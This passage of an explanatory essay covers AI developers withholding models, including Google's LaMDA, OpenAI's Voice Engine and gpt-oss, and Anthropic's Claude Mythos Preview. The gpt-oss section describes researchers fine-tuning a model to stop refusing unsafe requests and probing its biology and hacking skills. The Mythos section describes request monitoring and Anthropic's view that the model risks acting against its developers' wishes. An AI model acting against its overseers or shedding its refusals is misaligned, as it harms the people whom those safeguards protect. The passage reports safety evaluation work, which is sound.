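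If Branwen remembers the conversation correctly, Amodei explained the policy to an outsider a month before ChatGPT's release. That would be some of the best evidence that he did not make up the race argument later. But Branwen published his recollection only after Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, and there is no public record of the conversation.

Claude 3 started the dispute because, as Perrigo noted, it was by some measures the most capable model available to the public at the time. People who believed Anthropic had made a promise said the company had broken it. Some Anthropic employees replied that the company had never made an explicit commitment and had only been following a strategy at the time.

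Anthropic's published writing partly supports the employees. In the 2023 post, Anthropic said it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new abilities and planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. A company could keep that commitment and still have the best model on the market. Anthropic also warned that too much caution would leave safety researchers studying models far behind the frontier.

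It is harder to explain why Moskovitz and Branwen would both have misunderstood Amodei in the same way. An investor may hand over money because he thinks he has been promised something important, so Anthropic had good reason to correct any misunderstanding. Without a written version of the promise, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic broke its word, changed its strategy or let a convenient misunderstanding stand. But waiting for a rival to go first clearly did not become a lasting rule. Amodei told Kamath that the situation in 2022 had been a "one-time overhang", meaning an unused advantage that a company could give up only once.

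The first Claude release more or less followed the policy Branwen described. By then, ChatGPT had been available for over three months, and OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, the same day as Claude.

### Google's reasons for keeping LaMDA and Imagen

Google began holding back chatbots before Anthropic was founded. In January 2020, it described a chatbot called Meena but declined to offer a public demonstration, citing the difficulty of making such models safe and unbiased. When Google presented Meena's successor, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), in May 2021, it warned that a model trained on human language can absorb bias, imitate hateful speech and repeat misleading information.

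Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues at Google set out the problem in more detail in *LaMDA* (2022). Their largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 90 times as many as GPT-2. They found that making the model bigger improved its conversation but did much less for safety or factual accuracy. So they paid people to label its replies against a list of safety rules and fine-tuned the model on the labels. LaMDA then wrote several possible replies to each message and discarded any it rated unsafe. It also learned to look up facts with a search tool before answering.

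Both changes helped, but the researchers reported that LaMDA still fell short of human performance on safety and on supporting its factual claims. They also warned that users might treat the program as a person. In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, which Google denied.

Google offered stronger evidence for holding back LaMDA than Anthropic has offered for holding back Claude. Google had identified the hazard before ChatGPT existed, tested for it and published results showing that its remedies were incomplete. The results do not show how much harm a public LaMDA would have done, and Google never said how safe the chatbot had to be before release. In August 2022, Google began letting small groups of people in the United States try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which limited them to a few narrow tasks, such as a conversation about dogs.

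Google also withheld Imagen, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Saharia, Chan and colleagues presented it in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) and said they would not release the code or a public demonstration. Their two main reasons were that people might misuse the program and that its training data included large collections of web images that nobody had properly checked, among them pornography and racist material. In a first assessment, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

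The paper explained how Imagen worked, and other programmers soon began writing their own versions. Three months after the paper appeared, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, so anyone with a suitable computer could make realistic pictures without Google. As with GPT-2, withholding the model did not keep the ability scarce for long. Google's caution may still have kept some biased pictures from its own users, and it protected the company from blame for them.

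In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, answered that Google had to move more cautiously than a start-up because it faced more "reputational risk" if it gave people wrong information. He noted that language models could make things up, which mattered a great deal in search-like products. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said that Google had to be both bold and responsible.

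Reputation is a commercial concern, but it overlaps with safety in this case. Far more people relied on Google for facts than on any start-up, so a false answer from Google could mislead more people as well as embarrass the company. Google also had a financial reason to hesitate. It earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have little need to click on them. The New York Times raised this problem the same month. Nothing published shows that it was the deciding reason for withholding LaMDA, but it would also have made Google cautious.

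### Google's change of course

The New York Times reported in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, that Google's managers had declared a "code red" in response and that Pichai had moved several teams onto AI products. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and to create a faster route through its fairness reviews.

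On February 6, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and gave it to selected testers. An advertisement for it contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell sharply. Google opened a public waiting list in the United States and Britain on March 21, a week after Claude's launch, and described Bard as an experiment that could give wrong answers.

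Bloomberg reported in April that Google employees who tested Bard had called it a liar and asked the company not to launch it. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible AI reviews, overruled members of her team who had judged that Bard was not ready and might cause harm. Gennai replied that she had not decided alone, and that senior managers had approved a limited, experimental launch after considering the risks.

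Google had kept improving LaMDA, and a restricted experiment is less risky than putting a chatbot into its search engine. But Google published no result showing that the false and biased answers it had worried about for three years had fallen to an acceptable level by March 2023. The obvious change since the previous autumn was the popularity of a competitor's chatbot, ChatGPT.

Google can defend releasing Bard on safety grounds as well as commercial ones. Once millions of people were using ChatGPT, holding LaMDA back no longer protected them from a chatbot's false answers. But Bard could still add false answers of its own under Google's name, which was the risk Dean had described in December. Anthropic had waited to avoid starting a race, and that reason lapsed when ChatGPT appeared because the race was then already under way.

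## Voice Engine: OpenAI's voice-cloning model, previewed in 2024

Voice Engine is an OpenAI model that imitates a person's voice. It takes a text and a 15-second recording of someone speaking, and produces audio in which that person seems to read the text aloud. When OpenAI announced the model on March 29, 2024, it was already selling other uses of it, but let only a few partners use it to copy voices.

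OpenAI trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts, teaching it to predict the most likely sounds for a given text in different voices, accents and speaking styles. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains how it copies a particular speaker. The model takes the 15-second sample and its transcript, then uses diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it step by step until the result closely matches how that speaker would say the new text. The model does not need fine-tuning for each new speaker.

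Voice Engine can clone a voice from an ordinary recording. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes how doctors used audio from a school project video to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor. An impostor could have used the same video to clone her voice.

### The voices OpenAI sold and the cloning it withheld

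OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022. In September 2023 it used the model for Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT, and in November it released a text-to-speech service that other companies could build into their websites and apps. Both products offered only preset voices. The text-to-speech service had six, each cloned from a 15-second recording of a professional actor, and OpenAI withheld only the option of supplying a different recording.

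This restriction limits impersonation fairly well, since the voices of six actors are little help to a swindler who wants to sound like someone's daughter. It doesn't prevent frauds that work in a stranger's voice, such as a fake call from a bank, but those don't require cloning. The restriction also inconvenienced few customers, because most who want a web page read aloud don't need to choose whose voice reads it. In June 2024 OpenAI announced the same limit for GPT-4o, which could process and produce audio directly.

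In late 2023 OpenAI began testing voice cloning privately with selected partners. Age of Learning, an education company, used it for teaching materials. HeyGen translated videos into other languages in the original speaker's voice, and Livox tried it in communication tools for people who cannot speak. OpenAI required the partners to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and barred them from letting individual users create their own voices.

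### The launch planned for March 7

Almost a year after the preview, TechCrunch's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* (2025) reported that the service was still limited to a small group of partners. TechCrunch had seen a draft announcement for a larger launch on March 7, 2024, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool*, a rewrite of that report. OpenAI had planned to admit about 100 "trusted developers" first and open the service more widely later. It would have favored projects with a social benefit or a responsible new use. The draft priced a million characters of text at $15 in a standard voice and $30 in a higher-quality one.

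OpenAI postponed the announcement at the last moment. Three weeks later it presented Voice Engine without a way to sign up, and only the ten or so developers already testing it kept their access. The first stage of the launch it withdrew would have been limited access for 100 developers rather than a general release.

No public account explains what changed in those three weeks. The election was already scheduled before March 7, and the best-known political misuse of a cloned voice had happened in January. Someone at OpenAI may have reconsidered the same facts and become more cautious, or the governments and media companies it was consulting may have objected. All Global News suggests that OpenAI might have wanted to avoid regulators' attention, which is plausible, though regulators would have been worried about the same frauds. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost interest in selling the service.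 Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024) noted that it applied to trademark the name Voice Engine on March 19, which was twelve days after the abandoned launch date.

### Fraud, impersonation and the New Hampshire call

OpenAI's stated reason was that people might misuse synthetic voices. It wrote that speech resembling a real person's carried "serious risks, which are especially top of mind in an election year", and urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. When OpenAI introduced Voice Mode in September 2023, it had already warned that malicious users could impersonate public figures or commit fraud, and had given this as its reason for limiting the technology to voice chat.

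There was good evidence that the hazard was real. Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received an automated call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. Authorities were still investigating when OpenAI announced its preview. The call shows that somebody was willing to use a cloned voice to interfere with an election and could do it without much trouble, but not that it changed the result or that many listeners believed it.

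The call is much weaker evidence for withholding Voice Engine in particular, because whoever made it did not need OpenAI's model. Pindrop, a company that detects fake voices, analysed the recording and concluded that it was probably made with tools from ElevenLabs, a start-up that sold voice cloning to the public. Fortune reported that several start-ups offered such products, some to anyone and others only to business customers such as film studios.

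The published evidence on fraud is thinner. Global News repeats a ranking of voice cloning as the third fastest-growing scam of 2024, but a growth ranking doesn't show how many people lost money. OpenAI's two posts on Voice Engine report no test of how often its clones fooled relatives, listeners or a bank's security system. OpenAI began showing the prototype to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023, so it may have had better evidence than it published. Outsiders can judge the quality of the clones from the samples in the March post, but they can't compare the model's risk with that of competing models.

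### OpenAI's conditions and its service in late 2026

OpenAI said any broad deployment should include two safeguards. One was voice authentication, to confirm that people were submitting their own voices and knew they were doing so. The other was a "no-go voice list", to catch and block any voice that sounded too much like a prominent person's. OpenAI already required consent and used watermarking (hiding a signal in the audio that lets the company trace its origin) in the preview, though reports often group these measures with the two proposed for broad deployment.

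OpenAI's conditions for releasing Voice Engine were clearer than any it had offered for GPT-2, because an outsider could ask whether a particular safeguard existed. But OpenAI didn't say how often the authentication had to catch an impostor or how similar a voice had to be before it was blocked. It also never promised to release the model once both safeguards were ready. Jeff Harris, a member of its product staff, said in *OpenAI built a voice cloning tool, but you can't use it… yet* that the company wanted to understand where the technology was dangerous and have mitigations in place, which left the release date entirely to OpenAI's judgment.

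OpenAI has since built a cloning service, but most people can't use it. In March 2025 it released a new text-to-speech model that again came only with preset voices, and said it planned to allow custom ones later. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new AI voice models with customizable speaking styles* noted that GPT-4o's technology appeared to have replaced Voice Engine. In December, Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced broader access to a product called Custom Voices, which was Voice Engine's name before its preview. OpenAI limited it to "eligible customers", citing safe use. The same restriction applied when OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) introduced a newer voice model in September 2026. Developers who wanted a custom voice had to ask the sales department whether they qualified.

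As of late October 2026, OpenAI's guide for these customers requires two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence claiming ownership of the voice and agreeing to the copy. The second is the sample to imitate. The service rejects the request if the speaker departs from the script or the two voices don't match. Each organisation can make at most 20 voices this way.

| Safeguard | Preview, March 2024 | Late 2026 |
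|---|---|---|
| Voice authentication | OpenAI called it a condition of broad deployment | In place for approved customers, through the matching recordings |
| List of voices nobody may clone | OpenAI called it a condition of broad deployment | The guide mentions no such list |
| Speaker's consent | Partners had to obtain it | The speaker must record it |
| Watermarking | OpenAI marked all Voice Engine audio | The guide tells customers to preserve watermarks but doesn't specify which audio has them |

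So OpenAI has met the consent condition and has at least a working form of authentication. It may also keep a list of barred voices without disclosing it, since attackers could use a public list to see which names to avoid. Outsiders can't count that condition as met until OpenAI confirms the list exists.

The authentication also has a weakness. A swindler could use another company's tool to copy a victim's voice and have the copy read the consent sentence. Both recordings would match, and the check would pass unless the service could also recognise artificial speech, which the guide doesn't mention. Vetting customers is therefore probably an important part of the protection, and OpenAI would lose that safeguard if it opened cloning to everyone.

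On October 16, 2026, OpenAI gave all its API customers a related tool that creates a new voice from a written description, such as a warm adult voice with a certain accent. The tool doesn't use a recording, so there is no speaker to authenticate, but a persistent user might still get close to a famous voice by refining the description. OpenAI's guide tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person or public figure, and its *Service terms* (2026) forbid copying anyone's voice this way without express consent. Beyond such rules for customers, OpenAI had called in its 2024 post for a system that would detect and prevent such voices, but it has not published evidence that this tool has one.

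Voice Engine will probably never get the general release that OpenAI once considered. The technology behind the 2024 preview has become outdated, while its most sensitive use has stayed restricted. *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (Snell, 2026) reports that OpenAI will shut off three older text-to-speech models on January 6, 2027. One of them, tts-1, appears to be the Voice Engine-based service that OpenAI launched in 2023. ChatGPT's Standard voice, the likely descendant of the original Voice Mode, is due to be retired on December 11, 2026 (*ChatGPT Is Retiring Two Voice Modes Dec. 11*, TechRepublic, 2026).

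### What withholding one more tool could achieve

Other companies were already selling voice cloning, so OpenAI could not keep the technology scarce by withholding Voice Engine. At most, OpenAI could avoid making voice cloning cheaper, better or easier to find.

Voice Engine's lower price would have made little difference to most crimes. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* gives ElevenLabs' price as $11 per 100,000 characters, or $110 per million, about seven times the $15 per million in OpenAI's draft. A one-minute message of roughly 900 characters would have cost about 10 cents from ElevenLabs and just over 1 cent from OpenAI, a difference that would hardly matter to someone planning to steal thousands of dollars. The New Hampshire caller needed only one recording for thousands of voters. The lower price would matter to someone generating a different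 message for each of 100,000 victims, who would save more than $8,000.

OpenAI's reach is a better argument for caution. Millions of people already used ChatGPT, and adding voice cloning to it would have introduced the technology to many who would never have looked for it at a start-up. Some would have misused it on impulse, for example to humiliate a classmate. But the planned launch was for 100 vetted developers, who would have posed much less of this danger. OpenAI's reach is therefore a better reason for keeping cloning out of ChatGPT than for cancelling the March 7 launch.

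Withholding the model also kept useful applications from people outside the preview, including patients who had lost their speech. Carlos Pereira, chief executive of Livox, a preview partner, was impressed by the voices but could not put them in a product because the tool needed an internet connection and many of his customers lacked a reliable one.

The preview was also meant as a warning. OpenAI asked banks to stop using voice checks, governments to consider protecting people's voices, and the industry to develop ways of tracing where audio came from. Holding the product back probably made the warning more convincing, but some banks were slow to act. In July 2025, sixteen months after the preview, Altman told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authentication.

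### Voicebox and VALL-E 2

Two larger companies withheld similar models for similar reasons. In June 2023 Meta presented Voicebox, which could copy a style of speech from a sample as short as two seconds. Meta published a research paper but withheld the model and its code, citing the risk of misuse. It also described a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech. Meta was releasing the weights of many of its other models to researchers or the public at the time, so withholding Voicebox was unusual. In one respect Meta had a stronger case for caution than OpenAI, because nobody can enforce a consent check on a downloaded copy of a model.

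Microsoft's researchers announced VALL-E 2 in June 2024. It needed about three seconds of a person's speech to imitate their voice, and the researchers reported that its output matched human recordings on two standard test sets. They called it purely a research project, with no plans for a product or public access, and warned that people could use it to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. They also recommended that any version for real-world use confirm the speaker's approval and include a detector for artificial speech, which is close to what OpenAI had asked for in March.

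It is less clear that Microsoft gave anything up, since it had announced no launch date for VALL-E 2 and already sold custom voices through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* prohibited customers from imitating politicians or government officials, even with the person's consent. That rule would have covered the Biden call, and it is stricter than the consent requirement OpenAI set for its partners. Microsoft had therefore judged that it could sell voice cloning under controls in the election year when OpenAI decided to wait.

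## gpt-oss: OpenAI's twice-delayed open-weight model, 2025

gpt-oss is a pair of language models that OpenAI released on August 5, 2025, with weights that anyone can download. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller has 21 billion and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2, and Fortune (2025) called the plan "a pretty big about-face". The company postponed the release twice, and gave safety as the reason only the second time.

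### An unexpected result in June, safety tests in July

Altman announced the model on March 31, 2025, and planned to release it "in the coming months", Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* reported. He said OpenAI would evaluate it under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on models with dangerous abilities. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (2025) quoted him promising "extra work" because people would modify the model after its release.

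OpenAI first planned to release the model before the end of June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On June 10, Altman postponed it until later in the summer, writing that his researchers had done "something unexpected and quite amazing" that needed a bit longer. He did not explain what they had done or mention safety in the post, which Tom's Guide reproduced in *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025).

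On Friday, July 11, Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week but needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He gave no new date. He added that nobody could pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark also posted that the model "can't be deprecated" (retired), as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

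Phillips wrote in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* that the July announcement echoed the one in June, but OpenAI gave very different reasons for the two delays. This makes its safety explanation in July slightly more credible, because in June it had been willing to give a reason other than safety.

Altman had already given part of the July reason in March, when he promised extra safety work. That makes it less likely that he invented the concern to cover a missed date, but it doesn't explain the timing. OpenAI had known for more than three months that its testing would have to account for modified versions, yet it set a launch date before finishing the tests. Altman didn't say which areas were high-risk, what had prompted the additional tests, or what result would allow the release to go ahead.

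### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

Developers of open-weight models had usually tested whether the released version would refuse harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that a determined attacker won't use that version. To simulate such an attacker, the OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning and did not release the resulting models.

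OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. In one stage they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and it stopped refusing almost entirely while keeping its general abilities. For biology they also trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, and for cybersecurity they trained it on hacking exercises.

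OpenAI used these models to test whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss-120b up to "High", a capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework, and whether the release would significantly advance what people could do in biology with open-weight models. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

### The biology results

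The paper and the model card report five main biology tests. Most of them use harmless laboratory problems as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

| Test | Expert score used for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% (80th percentile) and 80% (consensus answer) | Between the two |
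| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The fine-tuned model answered questions well but was worse at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High capability level in biology even after the fine-tuning.

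The researchers mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on the know-how questions and lower on the other tests they ran themselves. In the model card, which reports results for a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 scored higher on the know-how questions as well. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, supplied four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model and o3 did about equally well on average. In a broader assessment that included attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

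If gpt-oss roughly matches o3, it is probably near the High threshold too. METR (2025), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described o3 as close to that threshold. o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, the exception being ProtocolQA. OpenAI could also monitor and restrict o3, but it can't do that with gpt-oss.

OpenAI had tried to build some protection into the weights by removing hazardous material from the training data and roughly halving the amount of some biology data. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the halving by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict, so halving the data seems to have had little effect.

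On SecureBio's four tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model, even when R1 could use a browser. OpenAI's own tests compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with R1 and two other Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was generally the most capable of the four, but at least one of the others came close on most tests. It was clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

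OpenAI did not give its competitors' models the browser or the malicious fine-tuning that gpt-oss received. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison therefore understates how dangerous those models could become. This understatement supports their conclusion, since the true gap between gpt-oss and the others is probably smaller than the measured one.

A larger problem is that a release can be dangerous even if it adds little to what is already available. This was also the weakness in OpenAI's reasoning about the last stage of GPT-2's release, but this time its researchers raised it themselves. They warned that a series of small steps could take open-weight models past the High threshold, and recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

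### The hacking results

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 challenges and held back a professional-level set for the final test. The training raised the model's score on that set by less than the margin of error, leaving it three percentage points behind o3.

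They also tested it on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. The results therefore don't show which model was more capable, but they suggest that all the models lacked skills a real intrusion requires.

An attacker can also keep trying. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. That might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

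The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that have little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained it heavily on such general skills, which may explain why a few more exercises didn't help. The reassuring result therefore depends on the underlying model being weak, and the same fine-tuning could achieve much more with a stronger one.

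The researchers list several reasons why they may have missed the model's full potential, including small training sets and fairly simple tools. METR also noted that OpenAI had not asked reviewers to consider attackers with more resources than the paper assumes. For example, a biology company might retrain gpt-oss at great expense for honest purposes and then publish the weights for others to build on.

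### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies hacking by AI systems, to review its methods. They saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and questioned its authors for an hour. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company asked for a review because few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such experiments.

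The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. It added training data on faulty laboratory procedures because the model was weakest there. It also created TroubleshootingBench, a benchmark whose procedures are not online, so a model can't have memorised them. It updated a virology test, added another technique for getting better results from the hacking model, and distinguished more clearly between questions a model had refused and questions it had failed.

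OpenAI declined to apply that technique to every test because it expected little further gain. It also kept ProtocolQA in the High assessment. One reviewer had wanted to drop the test as an imperfect guide to real laboratory problems, but OpenAI thought this would leave a major gap.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, while METR's own table lists eight, with one more partly addressed. In that one, METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it decides this through a holistic process, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not show METR the thresholds or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can examine how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, but without the thresholds they cannot check that the results fell below High.

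The review had other limits. OpenAI accepted only proposals it could carry out in 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and its nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, though it says its conclusions did not change. Even so, METR published its disagreement about the thresholds, which gives its account some credibility.

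### Before the delay or during it

If OpenAI ran these tests after July 11, they are probably the additional tests Altman wanted time for. If it had finished them by then, they show that the company took the danger seriously but don't explain why it postponed the launch. Neither the paper nor the model card gives dates for the tests, though both contain clues.

SecureBio finished its four tests before the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on July 11, a few hours before Altman's post. OpenAI must therefore have had a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, and some outside results on it, before it announced the delay.

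The comparison with Kimi K2, however, must have come later. According to the model card, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking appeared "partway through our process", and OpenAI then added them to its tests. This is the best evidence that OpenAI used the delay for safety work.

The date of the outside review is harder to establish. The draft that reviewers saw had results only for o4-mini, and METR reports that OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments in light of the reviewers' advice. If the review's limit of fourteen business days began on Monday, July 14, it ended on July 31, three working days before the release, so the review could have taken place at the start of the delay. But a review in June with the same limit would have fit the original launch date equally well.

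A text-only virology test suggests the earlier date. OpenAI lists one among the changes it made for the reviewers, and SecureBio had finished one, along with three other tests, before Kimi K2 appeared. Unless OpenAI had planned the test anyway, at least some of the advice had arrived by July 11.

OpenAI probably ran a first set of experiments before the postponement and more comparisons, perhaps with some repeated training, after it. This would fit Altman's word "additional". If so, OpenAI may have had a good idea by July 11 of whether gpt-oss could reach High, and the tests it is known to have run during the delay would have concerned the second question, how gpt-oss compared with other open models.

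On July 17, six days after the postponement, OpenAI published its safety report on ChatGPT agent, a hosted product that browses the web and carries out tasks. It treated the product as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues write that this made it especially important to test gpt-oss in the same field. It may also have influenced the decision to postpone, but this is a guess.

### Was OpenAI trying to catch up with Kimi K2?

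Many people suspected that OpenAI had postponed the launch of gpt-oss because of Moonshot's Kimi K2. *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, called Kimi K2 the best open model available "by a clear margin". OpenAI might have wanted time to improve gpt-oss, or simply to avoid launching it in the same week.

The evidence for this is almost entirely the timing. Gizmodo (2025) found no confirmation from OpenAI. Willison (2025) wondered on July 30 whether OpenAI wanted its model to be notably better than the Chinese ones, but he presented this as his own speculation.

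The evidence against the rumour is also partly hearsay. Someone at OpenAI told Interconnects that it was very likely untrue, but had an interest in saying so. Yuchen Jin, whose post Gizmodo quoted, had heard that OpenAI found "a big issue just before release". He would not say what the issue was, so it could have been a safety problem or an ordinary fault.

The test record gives a better reason for doubt. Wallace and colleagues write that they ran all their evaluations on a near-final version of gpt-oss, with abilities similar to the released model's. SecureBio had finished its tests before Kimi K2 appeared, so OpenAI seems to have had a model about as capable as the final one before it could have reacted to Moonshot's. This relies on OpenAI's own description, and a model with "similar" abilities could still have improved somewhat before release, particularly in skills that these tests don't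 measure.

Gizmodo also mentioned that OpenAI might have to retrain the model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of processor time. To repeat that in the 25 days between the postponement and the release, OpenAI would have needed 3,500 processors running continuously. It could probably have found that many, but it would have had no time left for testing.

The two models were also not close substitutes. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and is too large for the single processor that gpt-oss-120b can run on. In the model card, OpenAI compared gpt-oss's general abilities with those of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini, but not with Kimi K2's. That omission would be odd if OpenAI had spent a month trying to beat Moonshot.

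The test record doesn't rule out that OpenAI delayed the launch only to find a week with less competing news. If that was the plan, it worked badly, because Chinese developers released several more strong open models before the end of July.

The case for releasing gpt-oss became stronger during the delay, partly because other companies published the weights of their own models. In mid-July, the strongest open-weight model in OpenAI's biology comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss had beaten on SecureBio's tests. By August, OpenAI could also point to Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and the model card cites their progress as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

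## Claude Mythos Preview: limited to defenders of computer systems, 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but declined to sell it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to more than fifty organisations so that they could find and repair security flaws in important software.

A vulnerability is a security flaw that an intruder can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A "zero-day" is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't know about, so an attacker who finds one can use it before anyone has defended against it. Few people have the skill to find zero-days in well-tested software, which has limited how many attackers can use them.

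### The stated ground and the terms of access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the model's hacking skill as the reason for the restriction. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published the same day, attributes the decision "largely" to these skills. Anthropic did not restrict the model because of biological weapons, judging that the risk of catastrophe from new kinds of them would stay low even if anyone could use it.

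Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws, but a flaw is much less useful to an attacker once it has been repaired. Anthropic expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models before long. Delaying wider release could let defenders search first, leaving fewer flaws for attackers to find once they had such models. However, a repair protects only the people who install it, and some machines go years without an update.

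Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them could use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software.

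Anthropic monitored the partners' use but did not block any requests. It sorted suspicious requests into three groups: those that almost never have an innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm; those that defenders sometimes need but attackers could use to do great harm, such as writing an exploit; and common work with some potential for harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Blocking the second group would have stopped defenders from checking whether a flaw was dangerous. Protection against misuse therefore depended mostly on choosing the right users. If a partner's employee misused the model, or someone stole an employee's login, Anthropic would have had to notice in time.

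Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to sell other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test those safeguards first on a less capable Claude Opus model. For general release, it planned to block the first group of requests and, in most cases, the second. Anthropic thus set a condition for release, but it did not specify how many attacks the safeguards had to stop.

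The restriction did not apply to Anthropic's own staff, who had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview probably posed a greater risk of acting against its developers' wishes than any earlier Claude because it was so capable, even though it misbehaved less often. Withholding the model from the public did not reduce that risk, and it left Anthropic with a useful tool that most of its competitors lacked.

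### How good a hacker was it?

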